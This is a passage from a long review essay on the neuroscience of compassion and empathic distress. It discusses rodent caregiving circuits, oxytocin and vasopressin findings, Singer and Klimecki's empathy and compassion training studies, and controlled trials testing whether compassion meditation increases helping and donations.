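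Pregnancy shifts the balance towards care before birth, and by late pregnancy female mice respond to pups as well as mothers do. Deleting the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone from the galanin cells abolished this improvement. But virgin females can also learn to care for pups through repeated exposure to them, even without ovaries or a pituitary gland.

Hunger and stress can instead reduce caregiving. Virgin female mice deprived of food may neglect or attack pups, but those already used to pups don't become aggressive when hungry. A high dose of corticotropin-releasing hormone, which starts the body's stress response, made some hormone-treated virgin female rats kill pups, but earlier experience with pups prevented this. *agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* reports that male African striped mice cared for pups more after living alone and killed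 them more often after living in crowded groups.

This suggests a way to explain distress and compassion without assuming that people lose track of whose feeling is whose. A virgin female mouse can find a pup's distress call unpleasant, yet she may later retrieve pups that make the same call. If human compassion uses a similar system, an exhausted nurse might feel distress at a cry that would have made her feel tender after a night's sleep. Years on the ward might also protect her from the effects of exhaustion, as experience with pups protects a mouse from the effects of hunger.

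The analogy between mice and humans is limited, because a male mouse that kills a pup isn't overwhelmed by its suffering. *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking* notes that biologists think infanticide helps males reproduce. Avoiding a pup is closer to human withdrawal from suffering, but a mouse may avoid a pup simply because it is unfamiliar.

Two findings that Jamieson and Kohl review also suggest that care doesn't simply replace distress. The lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain, contains cells that respond to pups' distress calls and signal that the calls are unpleasant. These cells are also active while a female retrieves a pup, and first-time mothers retrieve pups less well when researchers damage or silence the lateral habenula. The unpleasantness of the cry may therefore help prompt the mother to act.

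In the second finding, weak stimulation of cells in the medial amygdala made male mice groom pups, but stronger stimulation could make them kill pups. This resembles Eisenberg's account of manageable and overwhelming feeling. Here, unusually, researchers changed the strength of the response directly, though stimulating cells with light is very different from hearing a patient cry out.

### Whether mice comfort adults with the same circuit

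Parenting circuits can explain compassion between adults only if animals also use them with adults. In 2020, the review *Parenting* listed as an open question whether parenting has its own circuits or uses general ones for social behaviour. A later study from Weizhe Hong's laboratory partly answered it. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* (2026), mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and this wasn't because they were more sociable in general.

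The researchers then silenced the preoptic neurons that had been active when mice interacted with pups, and the mice comforted stressed adults less. They also found a pathway from the preoptic area to the dopamine system that could increase or decrease both pup care and comforting. Mice released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during both behaviours.

Hong describes the circuits for parenting and comforting as the same, whereas Jamieson and Kohl describe a partial overlap. Partial overlap is the safer conclusion, because the silencing experiment shows that comforting needs some of the neurons used in parenting, and it may also need many others. Overlap in living mice also cannot show which behaviour evolved first. Comforting may have evolved from parenting, as UCLA Health suggests, or both may have evolved from a more general system for approaching other animals. Comparing species that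 differ in how much they care for their young and for other adults would test this better.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a different route to the ventral tegmental area in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*. They injected a mouse in the back of the neck with melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom, and put it with a cagemate. The injured mouse couldn't groom the spot itself, but its cagemate groomed the mouse and licked the injury. The cagemate did this less when a local anaesthetic had blocked the pain.

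The mice that tended an injured cagemate appeared to do so because they were stressed themselves. A drug that blocked a receptor involved in the stress response made them groom and lick less. When a transparent divider stopped mice from touching the injured cagemate, they had higher levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. Without the divider, the mice that groomed and licked most had the lowest corticosterone at the end, and so did the mice they had tended.

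Geng and colleagues then traced the response to cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone vasopressin into the central amygdala, which sends signals to the ventral tegmental area. Activating the amygdala cells made mice groom even uninjured cagemates. Mice also came to prefer a chamber where the researchers stimulated the connection to the ventral tegmental area, which suggests that the stimulation was rewarding.

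Shared distress led these mice to help, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that distress leads to withdrawal. They were in a box 20 centimetres square, where leaving was difficult, as in one of Batson's conditions, so a mouse that only wanted relief from its own stress would also have had a reason to groom. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that other researchers have questioned on similar grounds whether rodents help for another's sake. In one of Geng's tests, mice could move away from an injured cagemate. Given a choice between it and an uninjured one in a three-chamber apparatus, they spent more time near the injured one. They weren't simply avoiding distress, although they may have approached out of curiosity.

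In *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on this study, Fadok (2026) points out that most of the experiments used male mice, although vasopressin systems differ strongly between the sexes. The ventral tegmental area also contains several kinds of cell besides dopamine cells, and the researchers don't yet know which ones the amygdala activates. Corticosterone measured at the end of a session can't show how stressed an animal was at each moment. Fadok also separates caregiving into four steps: noticing distress, sharing it, acting on it, and finding the action rewarding. Someone who doesn't help could be failing at any of these steps.

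### Parents, oxytocin and giving in humans

Researchers can't silence neurons in people, so most human studies look for activity in the same regions. Jamieson and Kohl report that infant cues activate the ventral striatum and ventral tegmental area in mothers, often more strongly when the infant is their own. Mothers with stronger responses also tend to score higher on measures of attachment. These findings fit the rodent circuit, but activity in a reward region isn't enough to identify a parental feeling. Few scanners can resolve the small groups of preoptic cells that researchers control in mice.

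The hormone oxytocin is popularly credited with producing compassion. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* describes experiments in which a nasal spray of oxytocin changed how the amygdala and striatum responded to infants, increased adults' preference for infant faces, and made women more responsive to crying. Findings from oxytocin sprays have been hard to repeat. The best-known finding, from 2005, was that oxytocin made people more willing to trust a stranger with money. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, who included one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with several hundred men and found no overall effect. That experiment tested trust, so it doesn't refute the findings on infants, but many of those come from small studies using the same method.

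Animal research also suggests a narrower role for oxytocin. Mice without the gene for oxytocin or its receptor are slower to start caring for pups, but care almost normally once they have begun. In Geng's study, mice without oxytocin groomed injured cagemates as much as other mice did. In ordinary mice, blocking oxytocin receptors in the central amygdala made no difference either, but blocking a vasopressin receptor there reduced care. Fadok notes that mice lacking oxytocin from birth may compensate in other ways, and that oxytocin may still matter for other kinds of care.

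The evidence on giving is more direct because it connects brain activity to what people do. Ashar's marker for care, which drew partly on reward regions, is one example. Sylvia Morelli, Lian Rameson and Matthew Lieberman (2014) scanned 32 people who were empathising with others' pain, anxiety and happiness, then asked them about their helping outside the laboratory over 14 days. The septal area, a region near the middle of the brain that researchers had linked to care in animals, was the only one active for all three feelings, and people with more activity there reported helping more.

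Activity in the anterior insula, like activity in reward regions, can predict help. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation* (Mascaro, Darcher and colleagues, 2015) describes two studies that found this. In one, participants saw someone excluded from a ball-tossing game. In the other, they could take painful shocks in another person's place. In the two-pathway model, the insula belongs to the route that can end in distress. Mascaro and colleagues conclude that sharing a feeling sometimes causes compassion and help. But neither study changed insula activity, so the help could have had another cause, such as how much attention people paid to the sufferer.

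### Whether compassion is pleasant

Even if compassion uses the brain's reward system, it may not feel good, because reward has at least two parts. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull towards it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still make the facial expressions that rats make when they enjoy sugar, but they don't seek food and will starve beside it. Dopamine therefore seems to matter more for wanting than for liking.

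Most of the evidence that care is rewarding shows wanting rather than pleasure. Female rats press a lever for access to pups, and in one experiment they pressed more for pups than for cocaine. This shows only how hard a rat will work for pups, though Jamieson and Kohl take it as a sign of how much pleasure pups give. The dopamine release in Hong's mice is also ambiguous. A mouse that prefers the chamber where it received stimulation may have enjoyed the stimulation or felt relief from stress.

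Opioids are more closely associated with liking, but in rats, morphine suppresses maternal behaviour and a drug that blocks opioid receptors increases nursing. We would expect the opposite if mothers cared for pups mainly because opioids made it pleasant. However, morphine has many other effects, and nursing is only one part of care.

In humans, the evidence on how compassion feels depends on who is describing it. Ricard described love, while Singer's definition allows sorrow as well as warmth. Mascaro and colleagues define compassion as a wish and a motivation, and don't include pleasure. A nurse could want very much to help her patient and feel sad until she had done so.

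Three accounts of the nurse's feeling make different predictions about her.

| What her feeling is | Her mood when she can't help | Her mood when a colleague relieves the pain | Whether she takes an easy way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant in itself | Good | No better | No |
| A want without pleasure | Low | Better | Not while the patient needs help |
| Distress | Low | Better | Yes |

Batson's results fit the second account best, since his concerned participants mostly stayed and were cheered by the victim's relief even when they hadn't caused it. Singer's results fit the first account better, because her trained participants' positive feelings rose while they watched suffering they could not relieve. Compassion may therefore be pleasant for people who have practised it and closer to sorrow for everyone else. Researchers still lack repeated, separate ratings of pleasure and of the wish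 to help, taken before and after the sufferer gets relief.

Drugs could also help test whether compassion is mainly a want. If it is, a drug that reduces dopamine signalling should make people work less hard to help without making them feel less tender. An opioid blocker would be an imperfect test of the role of pleasure, because it would also affect shared pain. National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) reports that such a drug cancelled the effect of Lamm's placebo painkiller on empathy for pain. The dopamine account also has to explain why, according to the same workshop summary, older adults were more willing than younger ones to work and give money for others, although dopamine declines with age.

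Pleasure in the feeling itself would also be a poor motive for helping. If the nurse wanted only to enjoy feeling compassionate, she would have no reason to fetch the morphine, since she could enjoy the feeling while her patient was in pain. She fetches it because she wants his pain to stop, and any pleasure she feels when it stops gives her a reason to help the next patient.

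## Training the same people in empathy and then in compassion

If people can learn compassion, training should change how they react to the same kind of suffering. Klimecki, Singer and their colleagues tested this on women who had never meditated. In one study the women trained in compassion, and in another they trained in empathy and then in compassion. The idea of separating the two came from brain scans of Matthieu Ricard.

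### Ricard in the scanner

Singer wanted to scan an expert in empathy, much as researchers who study motor learning scan violinists. In 2007 Ricard lay in a scanner in Maastricht that showed his brain activity within seconds. In *From Empathy to Compassion in a Neuroscience Laboratory* (2015), he writes that he alternated about a minute of meditation with half a minute of rest. He began with compassion meditation. Singer, who then thought that compassion and empathy were the same, couldn't find the activity she expected, and in Mind & Life Podcast's *The Power of Two* (2025) she recalls wondering whether he was thinking about something else.

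The next morning he tried empathy alone. He pictured the orphanage children and someone close to him lying injured beside a road, while trying not to feel compassion. After about an hour he found this intolerable, so he went straight to the compassion session the team had planned for the afternoon. He writes that the images stayed as vivid as before but no longer distressed him.

Singer remembers Ricard seeing the documentary before the first compassion session, whereas Ricard places it on the evening after. In both accounts he went from compassion to empathy and back to compassion. The switch back is evidence that his distress didn't come merely from lying in the scanner for so long, because then changing his meditation should not have helped.

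He was only one case, and by the second day he knew what Singer was looking for. He also imagined different things in the two sessions. During empathy he "did not know how to engage" with the children and felt powerless, but during compassion he imagined taking them in his arms. Imagining something he could do for them may have been part of the relief.

Singer says that scans cannot distinguish an excited kind of reward, which makes a person want more, from the calmer kind that goes with affection, so she had to rely on what Ricard told her. His reports also shaped how other researchers read his scans. When Richard Davidson's laboratory in Wisconsin found activity in Ricard's premotor cortex during compassion meditation, Ricard suggested that it reflected readiness to help, as he explains in the Mind & Life Podcast's *Compassion and Care* (2023). In Ashar's study, however, premotor cortex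 was more strongly associated with distress.

### Compassion training compared with memory training

In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2013) compared 28 women who trained in compassion with 30 who trained their memory. All were between 18 and 35.

The compassion group spent six hours with a teacher learning loving-kindness meditation. Each woman pictured someone she loved until she felt warmth, then tried to extend it to herself, a neutral person, a difficult person and finally strangers. Afterwards the women attended evening classes and practised at home. The 26 who kept records averaged 5.7 hours of home practice, and those who practised more did not change more.

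The memory group's course had the same structure. The women memorised a route through Zurich with 34 stops and attached the items on a list to the stops, for example by picturing a carrot singing on the opera stage. The course controlled for the teacher's attention, the effort and the use of mental imagery, but it gave the women no reason to expect their feelings to change.

The researchers scanned the women before and after training while they did the Socio-affective Video Task, with a new set of 24 clips each time.

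Compassion training raised positive feeling for both the distressing and the everyday clips, and memory training did not. The researchers had also expected negative feeling to fall, but it didn't change. When the women watched distressing clips, activity increased more in the compassion group than in the memory group in four areas:

- the medial orbitofrontal cortex
- the putamen
- the pallidum, which like the putamen lies deep in the brain
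- the part of the midbrain that contains the ventral tegmental area

The researchers looked for changes only in brain regions identified in two earlier experiments with 46 beginners. This makes it easier for a modest change to count as significant, but it is fair because the regions came from other people's scans.

At the second scan, the researchers encouraged the women, as they watched, to use what they had learned. The results therefore show that after a short course people can feel warmth toward suffering strangers when prompted, but not that the women's unprompted reactions had changed. A busy nurse with three more patients waiting may not think to start meditating.

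The women may also have come to use the word "empathy" differently. Before compassion training, those who reported more empathy also reported more negative feeling (r = .69). Afterwards the correlation fell to .15, while in the memory group it rose from .65 to .82. Klimecki and colleagues suggest that the trained women had begun to think of empathy as something warm. If so, the empathy question did not measure the same thing at both scans.

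### Adding a week of empathy

Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues (2014), in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, then trained the same women in both. The emotion group had 25 women and the memory group had 28. The researchers recruited only women because earlier studies had found sex differences in social emotions. Klimecki and Singer describe the procedure, which ran as follows:

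1. Both groups watched a first set of videos in the scanner and rated their feelings.
2. The emotion group trained in empathy for about a week, with one full day, several one-hour evening sessions and practice at home. They imagined other people and tried to feel their suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". The memory group trained its memory on the same timetable.
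3. Both groups watched a second set of videos in the scanner.
4. The emotion group trained in compassion for another week, and directed kind wishes at people who were suffering. The memory group continued with memory training.
5. Both groups watched a third set of videos in the scanner.

| Emotion group after | Negative feeling | Positive feeling | Regions that became more active |
|---|---|---|---|
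| Empathy week | Rose | No rise reported | Anterior insula, anterior midcingulate cortex |
| Compassion week | Fell back to its starting level | Rose | Ventral striatum, medial orbitofrontal cortex, pregenual anterior cingulate cortex |

The pregenual anterior cingulate is further forward than the midcingulate. Memory training did not increase negative feeling or activity in the two regions that responded to the week of empathy training.

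The week of empathy training also made the women feel worse when they watched clips of ordinary life, such as people walking or talking. According to Ricard, one of them said she was beginning to see suffering everywhere on her morning train.

The empathy exercise was unusual because the women tried to set aside the self-other distinction that empathy requires. The week may have been a longer version of Batson's instruction to imagine oneself in a sufferer's place, which also raised distress. So the result is good evidence that practising this kind of sharing makes people feel worse, but weaker evidence that ordinary empathy does. Singer objects to the popular summary of her work as "empathy is bad and compassion is good". She says people need empathy to know that someone is suffering, and how badly.

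The researchers concluded that the two trainings changed networks that did not overlap. Other studies suggest a less clear separation. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* describes a meta-analysis of 16 imaging studies of compassion. The regions found consistently included the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate, which are linked to shared pain in Singer's model, but not the orbitofrontal cortex. One possible reason is that few of the 16 studies used loving-kindness meditation. Klimecki and colleagues said in 2013 that loving-kindness and compassion can be separated, but that they used one word for both for simplicity. Their training may mainly have strengthened affection, which people can feel for someone who is not suffering.

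### The fixed order

All 25 women trained in empathy first and compassion second. Suppose one of them rates her negative feeling at 5 before training, 7 after the empathy week and 5 after the compassion week. Compassion training may have lowered it. But she had also stopped spending her evenings trying to feel other people's pain, and the effect of that exercise might have worn off whatever she did next. Comparing her with the memory group can't settle this, because that group's negative feeling never rose, so there was no increase that could wear off.

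A third group that trained in empathy and then in memory would have shown how much of the fall in distress was caused by compassion training. If that group's ratings had also returned to 5, compassion training would not explain the fall. Without such a group, the researchers can say only that distress fell during compassion training.

Ricard's chapter describes one group that meditated on love and compassion and another that "worked only on empathy", which could mislead a reader. In the published studies, the women who learned empathy all went on to learn compassion, and the women who learned compassion without empathy were in the 2013 experiment.

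The order matters less for the rise in positive feeling. The women in the 2013 study had no empathy week, but their positive feeling also rose, as did activity in some of the same brain regions. Their negative feeling did not fall. Across the two studies, negative feeling fell only in women whose distress the researchers had just raised.

The 2014 study taught compassion after empathy, so it tested compassion only as a remedy. Singer holds that compassion protects carers from exhaustion, so a nurse should benefit from learning it before she starts work on a burns unit. To test that, researchers would train people in compassion first and then see whether a week of sharing others' pain still made them feel worse.

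Singer's group varied the order of training in its later ReSource Project, a nine-month programme with about 300 participants. After three months of attention training, one main group took the compassion module and then the perspective-taking module, while the other took them in reverse order. This helps to separate compassion from theory of mind, but not from empathy, which was taught in the same module as compassion.

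### Who took part and what they expected

The women in the 2014 study were mostly in their twenties, lived around Zurich, and were willing to give up two weeks of evenings. Their results may not apply to men or to experienced ward nurses. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* classes the study as non-randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The emotion group was about three years older on average, a larger gap than chance usually produces in groups of this size. Age probably doesn't explain why ratings rose and fell within the same women, but a difference in willingness to work on one's emotions might explain it.

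According to the review, the women practised for an average of 99 minutes a day in the empathy week and 66 in the compassion week. They therefore seem to have done more of the training that made them feel worse, although how much each woman practised was unrelated to her results.

A woman who has spent a week repeating "I feel your suffering" can guess how the researchers expect her to feel, and she can do the same after a week of kind wishes. Her answers may still be sincere, since people who expect to feel warmer often do. Brain scans don't remove the problem, because trying to feel a certain way also changes brain activity, as it did when Ricard changed his on request. Later researchers added placebo groups and random assignment to address expectations.

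### Less distress or more warmth

Suppose the nurse rates her negative feeling at 6 and her positive feeling at 1 while she changes the dressing. After training she might rate them 6 and 4, meaning she feels more warmth but is just as upset, or 3 and 4, meaning she is also less upset. The women in the 2013 study resembled the first case.

Klimecki and Singer take the unchanged negative feeling as a sign that a compassionate person doesn't turn away from suffering. That may be right, since someone who felt nothing bad about a crying patient would not be very compassionate. But the video task's single negative rating could have hidden a shift from wanting the clip to end towards feeling sorry for the person in it.

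Haakon Engen and Singer compared compassion with reappraisal in 2015, in long-term Buddhist meditators who watched the same kind of videos. Reappraisal lowered negative feeling most, while compassion raised positive feeling most and appeared to lower negative feeling somewhat too. The amygdala was more active during compassion than during reappraisal, so compassion doesn't seem to work by damping the emotional response. The meditators were experts, so the fall in negative feeling may not carry over to beginners.

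The best evidence that longer training lowers distress comes from the ReSource Project. *Decreased emotional reactivity after 3-month socio-affective but not attention or metacognitive-based mental training* reports scans of 332 participants before and after the three-month modules. Only the module that included compassion significantly reduced the negative feelings people reported when looking at images of suffering. Three months of training may therefore lower distress even if one week can't. But that module also covered gratitude and how to recognise and regulate empathic distress, so participants could have learned to feel less distress without becoming more compassionate.

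### What the videos leave out about helping

The women in both studies watched recordings of strangers they could not help, and they had no easy way to leave. The ratings and scans therefore can't show whether the empathy week made them more likely to withdraw or the compassion week made them more likely to help. Singer now calls compassion a motivation that can exist without action. Her example is Ricard, who wished the children well while in the scanner but could not do anything for them.

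Ricard anticipates the objection that a meditator who replaces distress with love only makes himself feel better. He replies that a calm, kind visitor comforts a patient more than a distraught one does, and that compassion strengthens the will to help. Both claims are plausible, but he offers no measurements from patients. His "burnout" also developed within about an hour, whereas nurses burn out over months or years, from long shifts and short staffing as well as from other people's pain.

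The researchers could have used Batson's method to test the behavioural claim directly. After each week of training, they could have let the women stop the videos early or give some of their payment to the people shown. If the two-pathway model is right, more women would have stopped after the empathy week and more would have given after the compassion week. The women in the 2013 study did play a computer game in which they could help another player at some expense to themselves. The compassion group's helping rose, while the memory group's did not. But nobody in that experiment had trained in empathy, so we can't tell from the game whether a week of sharing pain would have made them help less.

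## Compassion training against control groups, and its effect on helping

People who finish a compassion course may be kinder afterwards for reasons that have little to do with compassion meditation. Suppose a hospital gives its burns nurses a four-week course, with 20 minutes of guided meditation a day and a patient's story in every session, and then finds that they spend longer at the bedside. Four rival explanations are possible:

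- Practice time. Twenty quiet minutes a day might make a nurse more patient whatever she did with them.
- Expectation. She believes the course will make her kinder, and the belief itself changes how she feels.
- Familiarity. She has listened to a lot of patients' stories, and people tend to like what they know.
- The wish to please. She knows what the hospital hopes to see, so she lingers while someone is counting the minutes.

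A control group rules out a rival explanation only if its members get as much of the factor behind it as the trainees do. A waiting list rules out none of the four. The memory course in Klimecki's studies matched the compassion training in practice time but not in expectation. Expectation and the wish to please are the hardest to match, because trainees know they are taking a compassion course even if the researcher disguises the test of helping.

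### Meditation against fake oxytocin

In a 2021 trial, Ashar and colleagues tried to control for features of compassion training that memory training lacks. They randomly assigned 57 adults, all at least moderately interested in meditation, to three groups for four weeks. Everyone used an iPod application that played one true story a day about a person in need, with a photograph.

- 21 people meditated for about 20 minutes a day and directed part of the meditation at the person in the story. In one week they imagined the sufferer as a happy young child. In another they breathed in the person's suffering as hot, smoky air and breathed out relief as cool, clean air.
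- 18 people took a daily nasal spray of salt water. The researchers said it was oxytocin, gave them information sheets on how oxytocin increases compassion, and told them that the team was interested in its effects on giving.
- 18 people only listened to the stories.

The fake oxytocin controlled for expectation fairly well. Before starting, the meditators rated their expected gain in compassion at 6.0 out of 10, the spray group at 5.2 and the listeners at 3.7. At the end, all but one person in the spray group believed the oxytocin was real. Practice time was badly matched, because the spray and the story took only about two minutes a day. Allowing for missed days, the meditators practised for about seven hours in total and the other groups for less than one.

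The researchers scanned everyone before and after the training while they listened to the stories. They had chosen two sets of brain regions in advance, one related to reward and the other to theory of mind. Unlike the women in Klimecki's studies, the meditators were told not to meditate in the scanner, so any change would reflect how they now reacted without trying.

Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose in the meditators compared with the listeners, and this result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Meditators whose activity rose more also gained more on a combined score of compassionate feelings and judgments (r = .50), but the rise in activity was not reliably correlated with their donations (r = .28). Activity in regions related to theory of mind did not differ between the groups.

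Compared with the spray group, the meditators showed a similar rise only at a threshold not corrected for the many comparisons in a brain scan. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, 100,000 unchanged voxels would still produce about 100 false positives, which can clump into what looks like an active region because neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. The researchers required at least ten adjoining voxels, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They estimated that they would have needed 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw.

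The gap between meditators and listeners arose partly because the listeners' orbitofrontal activity fell, as did their activity in the insula, the amygdala and several other regions. Brain markers for care and distress, which might have shown whether one feeling had increased relative to the other, did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

### What happened to the donations

In the same scanning sessions, participants chose how much to donate, up to $100 per choice, and the researchers paid out one choice at random. *Effects of Compassion Meditation on a Psychological Model of Charitable Donation* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2016) reported the donation results five years before the brain data appeared.

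| Group | Average gift before | Average gift after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditation | $17.90 | $19.62 | +$1.72 |
| Fake oxytocin | $24.97 | $20.74 | −$4.23 |
| Listening only | $25.63 | $19.18 | −$6.45 |

According to the paper's abstract, meditation increased donations relative to the control conditions. This is true of the comparison with the listeners, where the difference in change was $8.17 (95% confidence interval $2.22 to $14.11), but mainly because the listeners' donations fell. The meditators' own increase was not statistically reliable. Against the fake oxytocin, the difference was $5.95, with an interval from −$2.33 to $14.23, so meditation may not have increased giving beyond the effect of expectation.

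After four weeks the three groups gave almost the same amount, and their changes differed because the meditators happened to start about $7 lower. People who give unusually little or unusually much on one day tend to give closer to their usual amount on the next, with or without training. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the effect and recommend that future trials balance the groups on their initial donations.

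The combined score for feelings rose in the meditators and stayed flat in the spray group, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. The researchers take this as an effect of meditation beyond what participants' expectations would produce. But the spray could have changed how people interpreted their feelings, as the pill did in Batson's experiment. Someone who feels tender after a dose of "oxytocin" may put it down to the drug and see no reason to act on it. If so, the spray group gave less than people with matched expectations normally would, and the comparison overstates meditation's effect.

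The results on distress are the hardest to reconcile with the two-pathway model. Listening to a sad story every day made the listeners less distressed, while the meditators' distress did not change. Meditation raised tenderness more clearly than any other feeling, but when the researchers tested the feelings one at a time, only distress statistically accounted for the difference in donations between the meditators and everyone else. In a separate online sample of 200 people, those who felt more distressed by a particular story also gave more to the person in it, even when the researchers controlled for tenderness.

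Ashar and colleagues suggest that moderate distress may prompt people to help while too much or too little does not, much as Eisenberg's account would predict. They also distinguish distress for someone else from distress on one's own account, though their ratings could not separate the two. A nurse who is no longer upset by burns may have got used to them rather than become more compassionate. The trial provides tentative evidence that meditation could slow this process of getting used to suffering, though the researchers did not set out to test that.

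### Keys, money and a chair

Three other experiments measured help directly, and all three reported that training increased it.

Klimecki's compassion trainees played a helping game from Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer's *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (2011). The player steers a figure through a maze to a treasure worth half a Swiss franc. Gates fall across the path, and she has a few keys to open them. She can also see another player, who sometimes runs out of keys, and she can use one of her own to open that player's gate. In some rounds, there is a 25% chance that she will need that key herself. The other players were really a computer program, and the instructions never mentioned helping, which makes it harder for a participant to guess what would please the researchers.

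After a one-day course and a few days of practice, helping rose by about half a standard deviation more in the 27 women trained in compassion than in the 32 trained in memory (partial eta squared .07, p = .05). The increase within the compassion group is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts just the predicted direction. Training did not change how much the women gave when they split a sum of money with a stranger. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that people divide money according to fairness norms, which compassion training may not affect, but they say the study wasn't designed to test this. They assigned the women to courses by availability, not at random.

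Weng and colleagues (2013) randomised participants and used a more closely matched control group. Of 56 adults, half trained in compassion and half in reappraisal, which meant reinterpreting stressful events in their own lives. Both groups followed recorded instructions over the internet for 30 minutes a day for two weeks. Each participant then watched a player with $10 give only $1 to a player with nothing. The participant had $5 and could spend any of it to make the first player give the second twice the amount spent.

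The researchers analysed the choices of 41 people. The 20 trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average, and the 21 trained in reappraisal spent $0.62. The difference is about 0.65 standard deviations, but only 52 cents. Spending in this game also takes money from the unfair player, so people could spend out of anger as well as concern. A follow-up with the same people, *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, tested these motives separately, with one game in which people could only help the victim and another in which they could only punish the unfair player. Compassion trainees gave more to the victim and did not punish more, so concern is the likelier motive.

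Condon, Desbordes and colleagues (2013), in *Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering*, tested helping outside the laboratory. Participants, who expected to take cognitive tests, sat in the last free chair in a waiting area, where two actresses occupied the other chairs. A third actress came in on crutches, wincing, and leaned against the wall while the seated actresses ignored her. Of the 20 participants who had completed an eight-week meditation course, 10 gave up their chair, compared with 3 of the 19 on the waiting list for the course.

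Mind & Life Institute's *compassion and mindfulness based meditation nurturing pro social behavior and social networks*, a page from the study's funder, describes the meditators as three times more likely to offer the seat, while the institute's *model behavior* says five times. Both figures fit the same data: 50% of meditators offered the seat, about three times the 16% of controls, and the meditators' odds of offering it (10 to 10) were about five times the controls' odds (3 to 16). Because the study was so small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 to 62 percentage points.

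The waiting-room test also came closer than any of the other studies to Batson's easy exit, because a participant who disliked seeing the woman in pain could look at a phone. But half the meditators had trained in compassion and half in mindfulness, or attention to the present moment, and the two groups gave up their chairs equally often. Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, repeated the test after three weeks of training by mobile app, with a cognitive-skills app in place of the waiting list. Of the people who had used a mindfulness app, 37% gave up their chairs, compared with 14% of those who had used the cognitive-skills app. Mindfulness training doesn't include practice in wishing others well, so the effect may come from something both kinds of meditation share, such as calm or noticing what is going on nearby. The waiting-room results are therefore weak evidence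 that compassion training in particular makes people help.

### Nine months of training

In the ReSource Project, which Singer led, each kind of training served as the control for the others. Valk, Bernhardt and colleagues (2017) describe the design in *Structural plasticity of the social brain*. The two randomly assigned main groups took the compassion and perspective-taking modules in opposite orders. A third group took only the compassion module, and a fourth did the tests without any training. Because every module had weekly classes and daily exercises, this design controls for practice time and group support.

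The researchers measured the thickness of the cortex before and after each module and compared each module with the other two.

| Module | What people practised | Where the cortex thickened, relative to the other modules | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Attention to breath, body and the present moment | Right prefrontal cortex extending to the anterior cingulate, occipital cortex | Attention |
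| Affect | Compassion, gratitude, handling difficult emotions | Right supramarginal gyrus extending to the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the middle and back of the left cingulate | Compassion ratings |
| Perspective | Taking a perspective on one's own and others' thoughts | Left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, right middle temporal gyrus | Theory of mind |

People whose compassion ratings rose more during the Affect module also tended to show more thickening in the right insula, with correlations of .28 to .37 in the three groups that took it. Singer's model links the insula to shared pain, so this is not quite what the model predicts. Measuring cortical thickness can't detect changes in the ventral striatum, which lies beneath the cortex. As in Klimecki's first study, part of the rise in compassion ratings may not have been a response to suffering, since ratings rose for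 neutral stories too.

Anne Böckler, Singer and others reported the project's results on generosity in 2018. Across a set of games and donation tasks, compassion training increased altruistic behaviour, such as giving money away, but not behaviour that follows social norms. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior*, which reviews this work, cites it alongside Leiberg's and Weng's games as evidence for the same pattern. The project's result is the strongest evidence that compassion training has an effect beyond that of meditation in general, because the other modules took as much time and commitment. Even so, people who have spent three months practising gratitude and kindness have a much clearer idea of how they ought to behave when a researcher hands them money than people who have spent three months watching their breath.

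### Ten weeks with a partner

Silveira, Godara and Singer (2023), in *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, tested a short exercise from the Affect module in which two people connect through an app. One describes a difficult situation from the past day and how it felt in the body, then something they were grateful for, while the other listens without replying. Then they swap roles. Of 218 adults in Berlin, 70 did this six days a week for ten weeks, 77 did mindfulness meditation alone for about as long, and 71 waited and then did the partner exercise.

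The researchers had predicted that the partner exercise would increase compassion more than mindfulness would. On questionnaires, compassion for others rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both groups compared with the waiting list, and the two groups did not differ. In the EmpaToM video task, compassion ratings rose by 0.08 standard deviations with the partner exercise and 0.01 with mindfulness, and neither change was reliable. Scores on the concern scale from Davis's questionnaire did not change reliably either.

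The questionnaire gains would therefore be expected if people came to think of themselves as more compassionate after ten weeks on a wellbeing app. They may also have become more compassionate, but comparing them with a waiting list can't establish that. Silveira and colleagues also measured distress, but only with the item from Davis's questionnaire about tense emotional situations. Agreement with it fell slightly over the ten weeks in the mindfulness group and stayed the same in the partner group, the reverse of what should happen if compassion training relieves distress. The trial did not measure helping.

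### What the meta-analyses add

James Kirby and colleagues (2017) pooled trials of compassion courses and found that the courses raised self-reported compassion by about 0.55 standard deviations, though only four trials had measured it. Christina Luberto and colleagues (2018) combined 26 trials of various kinds of meditation and found increases of about 0.40 standard deviations on self-reported outcomes and 0.45 on outcomes that others could observe, such as helping.

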